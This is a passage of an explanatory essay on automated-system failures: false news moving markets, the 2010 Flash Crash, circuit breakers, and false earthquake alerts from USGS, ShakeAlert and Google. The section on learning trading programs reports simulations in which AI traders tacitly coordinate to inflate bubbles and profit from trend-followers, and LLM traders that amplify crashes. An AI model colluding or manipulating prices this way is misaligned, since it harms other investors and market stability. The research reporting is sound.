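The market reacted and recovered within minutes. In *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, Brown used trading charts to estimate that the sell-off began about two minutes after the post and that prices returned to their earlier level within six. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 145 points, or about 1%, and recovered four minutes later, according to The Trade's *Don’t make a hash of it!*. Oil prices and US bond yields also fell. The Associated Press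 and the White House quickly denied the report, and most share indices finished the day higher, as KQED noted.

Estimates of the value that the S&P 500 lost range from $121 billion in WatersTechnology's *2013 Review* to $136 billion in The Week and $138 billion in WatersTechnology's *Lessons from the Hash Crash*. Such figures come from multiplying a brief fall in price by the number of shares in existence, most of which nobody sold, so they depend heavily on which prices the calculation uses. They do not measure what investors lost, because only people who sold near the bottom took a lasting loss, and whoever bought from them made a matching gain.

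### Who reacted to the post?

Many commentators thought programs had read the post and sold. Kwek (2013) described a market dominated by ultra-fast computers that scan news feeds. Shane Shook, a security specialist, told KQED that algorithms had picked up alarming words. Businessweek's *How Many HFT Firms Actually Use Twitter to Trade* (2013) reported a consensus that a handful of algorithms had sold shares, bonds and commodities. According to the magazine, other high-frequency firms, which trade automatically and very fast, then withdrew from the market, leaving fewer buyers.

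Programs that read tweets certainly existed. Gandel reported that the software company StreamBase had let trading firms use tweets in their programs since 2009. Sentiment scoring would probably have given a very low score to a sentence about bombs and an injured president. A program could therefore have sold on the post, but this evidence does not show that any did.

Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, inferred that people rather than programs had read the post and made the first trades. He found no reaction from high-frequency firms for the first 15 seconds, although most algorithms respond to data within milliseconds. He also thought that some programs might have processed the bad news without acting on it, which made them quicker to leave the market once prices moved. By his count, 20% of trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds.

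A person would take about fifteen seconds to read one line and press a button. A program could also take that long if, for instance, it waited until other accounts had repeated a claim or until prices started to move. Hunsader's observation is good evidence against a program that sells as soon as it detects the word "explosion", but it does not rule out one that waits for such confirmation.

Karppi and Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, argue that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make cause and effect difficult to establish, so they study the commentary on the crash instead. Karppi told Research & Development World that the crash was an example of algorithms working as designed, although people often cite it as a system failure. That is plausible for programs that follow prices, but because the algorithms are secret, outsiders cannot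 confirm that the code worked as intended.

Trading records can show some of what the code does not. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) examined the event on the Toronto Stock Exchange, where the data identifies the broker on each side of a trade. The paper ranked brokers by how fast they had traded that morning and looked at their standing offers to buy and sell.

Suppose a firm is offering to buy a share at $20.00 when bad news lowers its value to $19.90. The offer is now stale, and anyone who notices can sell the firm a share for ten cents more than it is worth. A fast firm withdraws the offer before this happens and gets to the front of the queue with a new one at the lower price.

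The records fit this pattern. Just after the false report, a faster broker's standing offers filled 11.55 fewer lots (usually 100 shares each) a second, relative to its earlier trading, and these trades were less profitable than those before the news. In the next period, when such trades were more profitable, its offers filled 46.29 more lots a second. Its overall advantage was 79 cents per second, about as much as an average broker earned from this kind of trading.

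The study provides much better evidence of high-speed trading than the press reports did, but it doesn't show whether software reacted to the post itself. A fast firm could have withdrawn its offers because its software had read the post or because prices in New York had moved. The study shows that who bore the losses depended on speed, but not who sold first.

The Wall Street Journal (2013) described traders who did not sell, and so avoided the fall, because they compared Twitter reports with dozens of other variables, including movements in the wider market. But price movements are an unreliable check, because a falsehood that enough people believe will move prices by itself.

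### The tariff pause of April 2025

This weakness was central to the third case. On 7 April 2025, investors were looking for any sign that President Trump might soften the large tariffs he had announced the week before. At about 8:30 a.m., a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what he was going to decide. In Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which retells a *Wall Street Journal* timeline, his answer begins with "Yeah", but the version NPR quotes omits the word. Someone could have mistaken the "Yeah" for agreement, although nobody has shown that the rumour began there.

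More than an hour and a half later, at 10:11, an anonymous account on X named Hammer Capital posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China. The account had roughly a thousand followers and a blue verification badge, which X sells to any user and which makes posts more visible. A second account, T3 Live, posted the same headline a minute later.

At 10:13 the headline appeared on an account called Walter Bloomberg, which had more than 850,000 followers. The account has no connection with Bloomberg News but often repeats its headlines in capital letters. The person behind it told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had looked for the story on the main newswires and found nothing, but had decided it was reliable because the market had already risen 4.5%.

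At about 10:15 a CNBC presenter read the headline aloud and said the channel would try to find the source. By 10:18 an employee who wrongly believed that colleagues had confirmed the headline had put it in an on-screen banner. Two minutes later Reuters published the story, citing CNBC. The White House denied it, and Reuters and CNBC withdrew it.

According to Dow Jones Market Data, the S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. By 10:41 it had lost $2.5 trillion. The index closed down 0.2% after its widest swing within a day since March 2020.

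The CNBC banner and the Reuters story came too late to cause most of the rise, which was complete by 10:18. The presenter's reading at 10:15 may have contributed, but by Walter Bloomberg's account the market had risen sharply even before he posted at 10:13. On the published figures, the gain started at 10:08, three minutes before the earliest post that reporters found. The market may only have been recovering from its low for other reasons. But Walter Bloomberg remembered seeing the headline on X at 10:09, and Hammer Capital claimed to have it from "trading desks", so the rumour may have circulated privately first.

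People carried out every step in the timeline that reporters could attribute, including the posts, the banner and the Reuters story. Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange cheered at around 10:12, according to NPR. Wealth Professional writes that the headlines set off high-frequency trading, but gives no trading data or firm's account. Automated trading must have handled much of the buying, as it does on any day. Claims that programs reading X started the rally, or that programs following the price made it much larger, would need evidence.

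The size of the early move is somewhat suspicious, because it is odd that accounts with so few followers could lift the whole market within minutes. Programs that monitor many accounts at once might explain it, or messages between traders who were desperate for good news. Order records that identify who bought between 10:08 and 10:13 could help to determine the cause.

The feedback loop is better documented than the role of programs. Traders bought because of the headline, or at least while it was spreading. Walter Bloomberg took the higher price as confirmation and sent the headline to hundreds of thousands of people. CNBC later said it had aired unconfirmed information while looking for the reason for the market's moves. The headline and the price rise seemed to support each other, so a program that required both before buying would have been no better protected than the people were.

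### Corrections

The 2013 post did the least lasting damage to prices and was the easiest to disprove, since anyone at the White House could see that no bomb had exploded. In 2025 the gain disappeared within about half an hour of the first known post. The index ended the day slightly lower, but investors were reacting to so much real tariff news that any remaining effect of the rumour would be impossible to isolate.

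United denied the story 13 minutes after the Bloomberg post, by CJR's times. The Fed study puts the denial ten minutes later, at 11:16. Both times are well before trading resumed. Nasdaq's halt lasted more than 80 minutes and gave people time to read the denial. Circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically, serve the same purpose. The halt ended the panic but did not restore Friday's price, and United's shares took the longest to recover of the three cases.

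The halt also came after the shares had already climbed from $3 to about $8. The earliest reported time for a published denial is one minute before the halt, so some buyers had probably decided that the price was absurd, or had recognised the article, without waiting for United. People who read the article had a chance to buy a $12 share for a few dollars, but Out-Law News quotes Tribune's complaint that apparently nobody who passed the story on had read it.

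No single check would have caught all three reports. Searching for an earlier copy of the article would have caught the United story, but the 2013 post and the tariff headline were newly written. A program that waited for a second news organisation to confirm a report would have ignored the hacked post, provided that nobody else repeated it. In 2025 the same program would have accepted the false headline at 10:20, when Reuters repeated CNBC's banner, and bought two minutes after the rally ended.

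## The Flash Crash of 2010: programs that react to one another

In 2025 a rumour helped raise a price, and traders took the rise as confirmation of the rumour. Programs can form the same kind of loop without a rumour if each one bases its next action on what another has just done. The price of a textbook about fruit flies is an example simple enough to work out by hand.

### A $23 million textbook

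In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

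Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it had to charge more than profnath did. Both rules make sense alone. Together, they multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After n rounds, the price is the starting price times 1.2684ⁿ, so it grows by almost 27% a round and doubles about every three rounds. If the product of the two sellers' multipliers were exactly 1, the prices would repeat forever. If it were below 1, they would shrink towards zero, as happens when two sellers keep undercutting each other. Here the product was above 1, so the price kept rising even though profnath undercut its rival every day.

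Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Nobody recorded where the spiral began, but if $134.97 was a normal price, the number of rounds to the peak is

ln(23,698,655.93 ÷ 134.97) ÷ ln(1.2684) ≈ 50.8

That is about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. Starting instead from $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, would add fewer than six rounds. The formula closely fits Eisen's observations. Applying it for eight rounds to the $3,536,675.57 he saw on his second day gives a figure within $50 of the peak.

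A maximum price in either program would have stopped the spiral. Neither had one, so the prices rose until somebody noticed, or so Eisen assumed. The error cost the sellers little because no customer would pay millions for the book. In a financial market, however, other programs trade at whatever price the loop produces.

### A sale that sped itself up

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% amid worries about Greece's debts. In a few minutes they fell a further 5–6%, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) spent nearly five months reconstructing what became known as the Flash Crash. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), places one large automated sale at the start of the crash, although the commissions expressed no view on the staff's conclusions.

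At 2:32 p.m., a company that Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500. The contracts were worth about $4 billion, according to *Causes of the May 6th “flash crash”*, a post on an investment blog. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself, because it gains on the futures if the market falls.

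WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the company could have sold the contracts in one block, given the job to a broker or placed the orders manually. Instead it used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The staff report compares this with an earlier sale by the same company, which used manual orders and programs that also considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole order on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

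The program's only feed was trading volume. Its rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading means many willing buyers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used this assumption as a cautionary example. On 6 May, much of the trading came from high-frequency firms, which hold contracts only briefly. They bought contracts from the program and resold them, often to one another. The staff called this "hot-potato" trading. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13 p.m., these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. According to the report's summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), this trading raised volume and so made the fund's program sell faster.

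As a simplified example, suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands eight times within the minute as firms pass it on. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume.

| Minute | Contracts the program sells | Total contracts traded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 17,200 |
| 2 | 1,548 | 22,384 |
| 3 | 2,015 | 26,116 |
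| 4 | 2,350 | 28,804 |
| Eventually | 3,214 | 35,714 |

As with the textbook, the outcome depends on a product, here 0.09 × 8 = 0.72. Because the product is below 1, volume levels off at 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 times its original level. If nobody resold the contracts, the program's sales would level off at 989 contracts a minute, and it would need well over an hour to finish. If each contract changed hands 12 times, the product would be 1.08, and both volume and sales would grow until the order ran out. These numbers are invented, but the real program averaged 3,750 contracts a minute. The calculation doesn't include price, so a fall in price doesn't slow the selling.

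Other traders also sold in response to the falling price, and their selling lowered it further. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the combined selling pushed the E-mini down about 3%. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level, even though trading was extremely heavy.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, detected that further sales would push the price too far and stopped trading for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb. The fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until about 2:51.

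### From futures to single shares

The fall spread from E-mini futures to US shares because the two are closely linked. When the futures became cheaper than the shares they represent, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares, which pushed share prices down too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, also fell by about 3%.

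The staff described what followed as a second crisis, in individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that paused when prices moved sharply, so that people could check for bad data or excessive losses. One firm loses little by pausing, but many paused at about the same time, which removed buyers from a falling market. Some firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves began sending those orders to the exchanges, which added to the selling there.

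For some shares, the only offers left were placeholders at prices such as one cent or $100,000, which market makers had posted to meet a duty to quote a price. The market makers had never expected anyone to trade at those prices, but their offers were automatically matched with other investors' orders to trade at the best available price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

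The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. Their cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, because an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price had to accept the loss. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### Disputed causes

CME objected to the emphasis on the fund's order. It pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day, and less than 9% of those traded while the program was running. It also said that the order was a legitimate hedge, that traders were already nervous, and that the program made more than half its sales while prices were recovering.

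The percentages are weaker evidence of the order's effect than they seem. The program was designed to sell about 9% of volume, so its share would have stayed near that level however much damage it did. Volume also included contracts that high-frequency firms traded repeatedly among themselves. Judging the order's effect requires comparing its size with the number of contracts that buyers were willing to keep, which was very small by 2:45.

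The timing is a better objection. If the same program could sell about 40,000 contracts into a rising market, selling at that speed was not enough on its own to cause a crash. The state of the market also mattered, including how many buyers were left and how other programs responded to the fall. This fits the staff's account, which also attributes the crash partly to a nervous market, but it rules out the simpler explanation that one careless order caused the crash by itself.

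Many people blamed high-frequency traders instead. In a survey a month after the crash, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to that day's volatility. Kirilenko and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with CME records that identify the account behind each E-mini trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. On 6 May these firms traded much as they had on the previous three days, with small holdings and high volume.

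This result shows that the firms didn't start the crash, but their trading could still do harm. A firm that never holds many contracts can buy from a large seller for only a short time before it has to sell too. Other traders usually buy those contracts, but on 6 May too few did, and the result was the hot-potato trading. Kirilenko and colleagues also concluded that the firms' responses to the selling made the market more volatile.

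In 2015 US prosecutors alleged that Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. A program that reads the list of waiting orders may treat large offers to sell as a sign that the price will fall. According to the prosecutors, Sarao's software kept such offers near the market price for much of 6 May and moved them as the price changed. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

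Neither charge required proof that Sarao had caused the crash. His fake offers could have discouraged buyers and made the market more fragile before the steepest fall. But by the authorities' own timeline, he switched the software off at about 2:40, just before that fall began, and he had used similar methods on other days without causing a crash. He may have contributed, but the evidence that the fund's program did is stronger, because it kept selling throughout the fall and its volume rule explains why its sales accelerated.

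### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. The halt gives people time to check the news and interrupts the loop, whatever started it, because programs cannot trade on each new price while the market is closed. Setting the threshold too low can cause false alarms, while setting it too high can make the halt come too late.

In 2010, US exchanges had a circuit breaker for the whole market, but it would halt trading only if the Dow fell by 10%. At its lowest that day, the index was down about 9%. The exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading in a single stock. Later that month, the chair of the SEC told Congress that the agency was working with the exchanges on such a rule.

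The first circuit breakers for individual shares, introduced in June 2010, paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. A trade at an absurd price could still take place before the pause. Since 2013 the exchanges have instead blocked trades outside a moving band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% in either direction. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The SEC also banned the placeholder quotes that had allowed trades at one cent.

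The market-wide rule changed in 2013 too. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

Falling prices triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus pandemic. Each time, the exchanges stopped and restarted trading as planned, and none of those days turned into another Flash Crash. The halts did not prevent large losses, and on 16 March the S&P 500 closed down 12%. This does not mean the circuit breaker failed, because the economic news was real. But the episode is only modest evidence that halts help, since nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without them.

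Halts in single shares have sometimes added to the confusion. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, many within the first hour or so of trading. An exchange-traded fund owns a collection of shares, and arbitrageurs normally keep the fund's price close to the value of those shares. They could not easily do this while so many funds and some of their shares were halted, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

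China had a worse experience with a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The thresholds were so close together that after the first halt investors had reason to sell before the second one trapped them, so the circuit breaker in effect became another input they traded on. The market closed early on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January after less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule.

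### Programs that learn to trade

The program that sold the E-minis followed a fixed rule, so investigators could find out why it sped up. Researchers now simulate traders that develop their own rules. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which programs learn by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the profit from every possible action in every market situation, and updates it after each trade. No one instructs the programs to cooperate, and they can't communicate.

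In the first experiment, several programs received information about an asset's value. If they all traded on it aggressively, they moved the price against one another and reduced their profits. The programs often learned to hold back, which left them all better off. When prices contained little random noise, they held back because each had learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a certain level and cause the others to trade aggressively too. When there was a lot of noise, a few bad results led the programs to permanently stop trading aggressively, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of noise, the programs competed normally.

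In the second experiment, the programs could plan ahead, and they traded alongside trend-followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. After good news, the programs bought enough to push the price above the asset's value. The trend-followers then bought as well, and the programs gradually sold to them at a profit.

Cooperation of this kind should be difficult. Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that once the price is far too high, each program has a reason to sell before the others do. A program that refuses to take part at the start is also hard to punish, because there is no bubble yet to burst. The programs still learned to coordinate by responding to price levels, and they made the market much less stable when there was enough trend-following.

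These results come from a model, and nobody has shown such a scheme operating in a real market. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they could not easily recognise such a scheme. He considers the results credible because an algorithm, unlike a person in a laboratory, has no awareness of being in an experiment. But that argument applies only to the programs, and the simulated market around them is much simpler than a real one. Real trend-followers who kept losing money might change their strategy or give up.

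In a separate model, described in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of trading program on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies: a cautious arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd-follower that chases recent price movements. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators had the fewest but longest.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) uses the same three types to explain how herd-followers can do lasting harm. A herd-follower sells as soon as the price falls, which soon ends its own losses but pushes the price down further for everyone else. The pilot could not measure this effect because Zheng's programs learned from recorded prices, which their trades could not change.

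Aldridge's own model includes it. In its simplest form, the price change in each period is

r(t) = β × D(t − 1) + η(t)

D(t − 1) is +1 if the price rose in the previous period and −1 if it fell, and η(t) is random news. The feedback from traders is measured by β, which is positive if they mostly follow the last movement and negative if they mostly trade against it. When the feedback is as strong as typical news, a fall has an 84% chance of being followed by another if β is positive, but only a 16% chance if β is negative. A run of falls therefore lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

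The two markets are equally volatile, and large falls are equally common in both. A regulator cannot tell them apart by the size of price changes alone, which is what triggers circuit breakers. Aldridge suggests counting how often a price change has the same direction as the one before it.

In the same model, firms that earn money by standing ready to buy and sell can dampen the herding. But if too many traders follow the trend, these firms all leave at once, and they return only after trend-following has dropped well below the level that drove them out. This resembles the disappearance of buyers in 2010, although Aldridge derives it from equations, not from records of that day.

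*Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) applies arithmetic much like that behind the textbook prices to programs that choose investments partly by recent returns. Whether small disturbances fade or grow depends on the product of four factors: how much each trade moves the price, how many programs trade alike, how strongly they respond to the last return, and how much of their shared position remains after a penalty for crowding. Reducing any of these makes the market more stable.

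Language models can also amplify a fall in prices. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) describes simulations in which a large sale lowered the price by 2.6% when no traders used language models. With 200 traders using a DeepSeek model, the same sale caused a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 it caused one in 94%. These traders sold once they were losing money. Traders using Google's Gemini bought some of the shares as the price fell, but with 600 of these traders the sale still caused a crash in 58% of runs. Every trader in a run used the same model, which probably makes crashes more likely than in a market where traders use different models.

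Real markets do not seem to have reached that point. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that the financial system had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten its stability, but expected the risk to grow, according to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders at large firms expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an AI agent might go rogue, but these traders have an obvious interest in that view.

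If learning traders become common, Aldridge's test could help regulators identify markets in which falls tend to continue. When feedback is as strong as the news, 27 periods are enough for the test to be right at least 95% of the time. When feedback is a tenth as strong, guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about 2,700 periods. With prices recorded every minute, 27 periods last 27 minutes, which would have been too long to stop the Flash Crash, because its steepest fall was over in less than five minutes.

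## Automated earthquake reports and warnings

Feedback loops like those between trading programs are mostly absent from earthquake reporting, because reporting an earthquake cannot cause one. The main problems are errors in the feed and the lack of time to check it. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes, publishes most of its US reports automatically, and other programs turn them into news stories. Early warning systems alert phones while an earthquake is still happening, which leaves only seconds to check the data.

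### An earthquake from 1925

In June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the recorded location of an earthquake that struck Santa Barbara, California, on 29 June 1925. According to *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, USGS's public list of its serious mistakes, the agency's notification software misread the year in the revised record as 2025. At 4:49 p.m. on 21 June, the software emailed subscribers about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake.

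The *Los Angeles Times* used a program called Quakebot, which copies the figures from a USGS alert into an article template. The newspaper published a report of the earthquake and then retracted it. The first entry in the newspaper's correction log, which iMediaEthics reproduces, is from 4:55 p.m., so the false article went uncorrected for at most six minutes. USGS posted a correction about an hour after the alert.

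The earthquake data was stale, like the 2002 article about United Airlines that Google News listed as new. The United article had no date, but the earthquake alert was dated eight years in the future, so a rule that rejected future dates would have stopped both the email and the earthquake article.

Readers could also have checked the report against other evidence. The earthquake never appeared on the USGS website, and nobody posted about feeling it, although millions of people would have felt a real one (AP, *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*). Such posts usually appear before the official alert because USGS takes about two and a half minutes on average to process a Californian earthquake (USGS, *FAQs*).

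The newspaper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each Quakebot post before publication. Yet on the day, it announced that it had deleted "an automated tweet" about the earthquake, and Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017) attributes both the article and the tweet to the newspaper's automated software. An editor may have approved the article while the tweet went out unreviewed, or both may have gone out unreviewed. Any review lasted at most a few minutes. The newspaper said that Quakebot posts rely on USGS alone, so an editor who compared the article with the alert would have found that they matched.

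Quakebot had reported hundreds of earthquakes by then, and this was its first known major error. USGS changed its software and, according to one of its staff, added a step in which a person confirms such alerts.

### Other false earthquakes in the feed

The USGS errata list contains many other false reports. These are some of the larger ones:

| Date | False report | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
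| February 2011 | Many earthquakes around Yellowstone, including one of magnitude 4.6 | Equipment that transmits sensor data malfunctioned |
| August 2012 | Three magnitude 5.1 earthquakes in California | A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck far below the sea off Russia |
| February 2015 | A magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Puerto Rico | A tsunami warning centre made an error during a test |
| December 2016 | A magnitude 8.0 earthquake in Mexico | A regional system submitted the wrong magnitude for a 3.5 earthquake |
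| March 2020 | A magnitude 5.5 earthquake in California | Waves from a magnitude 7.5 earthquake near Russia produced a false event, which an analyst released by accident |

Distant earthquakes are a recurring cause of false reports. Waves from a very deep earthquake arrive abruptly, much like those from a small one nearby, and the software may classify them as several local events. In May 2015, earthquakes off Alaska and Japan both produced false reports in California. A seismologist quickly deleted the false events, but another software fault prevented the deletion notices from reaching subscribers.

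People make mistakes in this process too. In August 2010 a seismologist in Utah confirmed a false event, and staff took about 35 minutes to cancel it. A year later an analyst accidentally deleted a real magnitude 3.5 earthquake near San Leandro, California. The system emailed subscribers a notice to disregard the event, but it did not email them again when staff restored it, because it sent updates only if the magnitude had changed significantly.

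USGS could hold back more doubtful reports, but it says that stricter standards have blocked reports of real earthquakes. False reports therefore still reach the feed, and newspapers repeat them. In March 2026 the feed listed several earthquakes in California that never happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8. The *Sacramento Bee* published one through an automated service, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The false reports did not set off phone alarms.

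### Seconds of warning

Early warning relies on an earthquake sending out two main kinds of wave. The faster P-waves usually do little damage, while the slower S-waves shake the ground harder. Sensors near the source detect the P-waves, software estimates the earthquake's location and size, and an alert travels to phones almost instantly.

In the earth's crust, S-waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second. The warning time is therefore approximately

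distance from the source ÷ 3.5 − time taken to send the alert

If an alert goes out eight seconds after an earthquake begins, and strong shaking reaches a town 70 km away after 20 seconds, people there get 12 seconds' warning. Anyone within 28 km gets none, although the shaking is usually worst there. Each extra second the software takes to refine its estimate shortens the warning and widens the area that gets none.

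ShakeAlert, which USGS operates, has issued public warnings since 2019 and now covers California, Oregon and Washington. It sends its estimates to several services, which apply their own thresholds. MyShake, a phone app, sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or higher to people where the system expects at least "weak" shaking, according to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*. The federal Wireless Emergency Alerts require magnitude 5.0 and "light" shaking, which is one level stronger.

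### The false warning for Nevada

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a warning for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away, got phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on.

ShakeAlert had received signals from five sensors near the border between California and Nevada. After a preliminary analysis, USGS (2026) reported that three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres had failed. The fourth sensor was faulty, and the fifth was in a town and had picked up local noise. Such noise is common but rarely strong enough to matter. ShakeAlert has safeguards against such signals, but they did not stop the alert.

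Three of the five sensors had the same communications problem, so the five together were weaker confirmation than they seem. By contrast, officers who checked missile alarms against satellites and radars were comparing sources that were unlikely to fail together. ShakeAlert could have waited for more distant sensors, but that would have reduced the warning time it is meant to provide.

*After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) describes the search for the original malfunction. Christie Rowe, who directs Nevada's seismological laboratory, said a faulty power system at one station had contributed. A scientist at Berkeley, which helps operate ShakeAlert, said the system should have discarded the bad data. ShakeAlert's operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations.

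The earthquake disappeared from the USGS website within moments, but accounts differ on when the agency cancelled the alert. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, puts the cancellation several minutes after the warning, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* puts it roughly an hour after. Even the earlier cancellation would have come too late to stop people taking cover. At least one television station, KTVU, also reported the earthquake, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*.

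California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the error drew attention to the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. The Department of the Interior called the cause purely technical. Both could be true, since staff shortages can leave technical faults unrepaired, but the published analysis contains no evidence that this happened. Five members of Congress asked USGS what checks it makes before it alerts the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), in *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry*). USGS said in January that it was changing how its software recognises false signals.

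### Turkey, 6 February 2023

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts use phones as sensors, so they can work in countries without a dense network of seismometers. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen et al., 2025, *Science*) describes the method. When a stationary phone detects sudden movement, it sends Google the strength of the movement and an approximate location. Google's servers look for an earthquake that would explain where and when many phones moved. Once confidence in a detection is high enough, they estimate the earthquake's magnitude and send alerts.

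There are two kinds of alert. "Be Aware" is for light shaking and does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting. "Take Action" is for stronger shaking, and it fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm regardless of the phone's settings.

At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey. Google's first estimate, after 7.1 seconds, was 4.5, and its highest was 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so the earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as the highest estimate implied.

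BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent only 469 Take Action alerts for this earthquake. About half a million people received the quieter alert, which would not have woken many of them. Google sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and nearly four million quieter ones for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake later that day. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

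Google told the BBC that every early warning system has difficulty with large earthquakes. This is partly true, because a large earthquake can still be growing when the first estimates come out. The first Turkish earthquake began as a magnitude 6.8 rupture on a smaller fault before it spread to the main one. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the seismometer data through EPIC, one of the algorithms that ShakeAlert uses. EPIC's first estimate was magnitude 5.6 and its highest was 6.7, so it followed the early rupture well but missed most of the later growth. But Google's estimate never came close to the magnitude of even the early rupture.

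Part of the problem was that Google's algorithm stopped collecting data for its estimate after 10 seconds. It also included phones that had registered the earthquake late because they were picking up too much background movement. Google extended the limit to 30 seconds and began excluding such phones. It also stopped its alerts from making phones vibrate, because the vibration could feed back into the phones' sensors and interfere with the detection of aftershocks.

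The *Science* paper also gives results from running the revised algorithm on data from the first earthquake. The magnitude estimate started at 4.6 after 6.3 seconds and rose to 7.4 after 24 seconds. Ten million phones would have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and another 67 million would have received the quieter alert.

These figures are probably optimistic, because Google tested the algorithm on the same earthquake that had prompted the changes. People nearest the source would also have gained least, because the S-waves would have travelled more than 80 km by the time the magnitude estimate reached 7.4.

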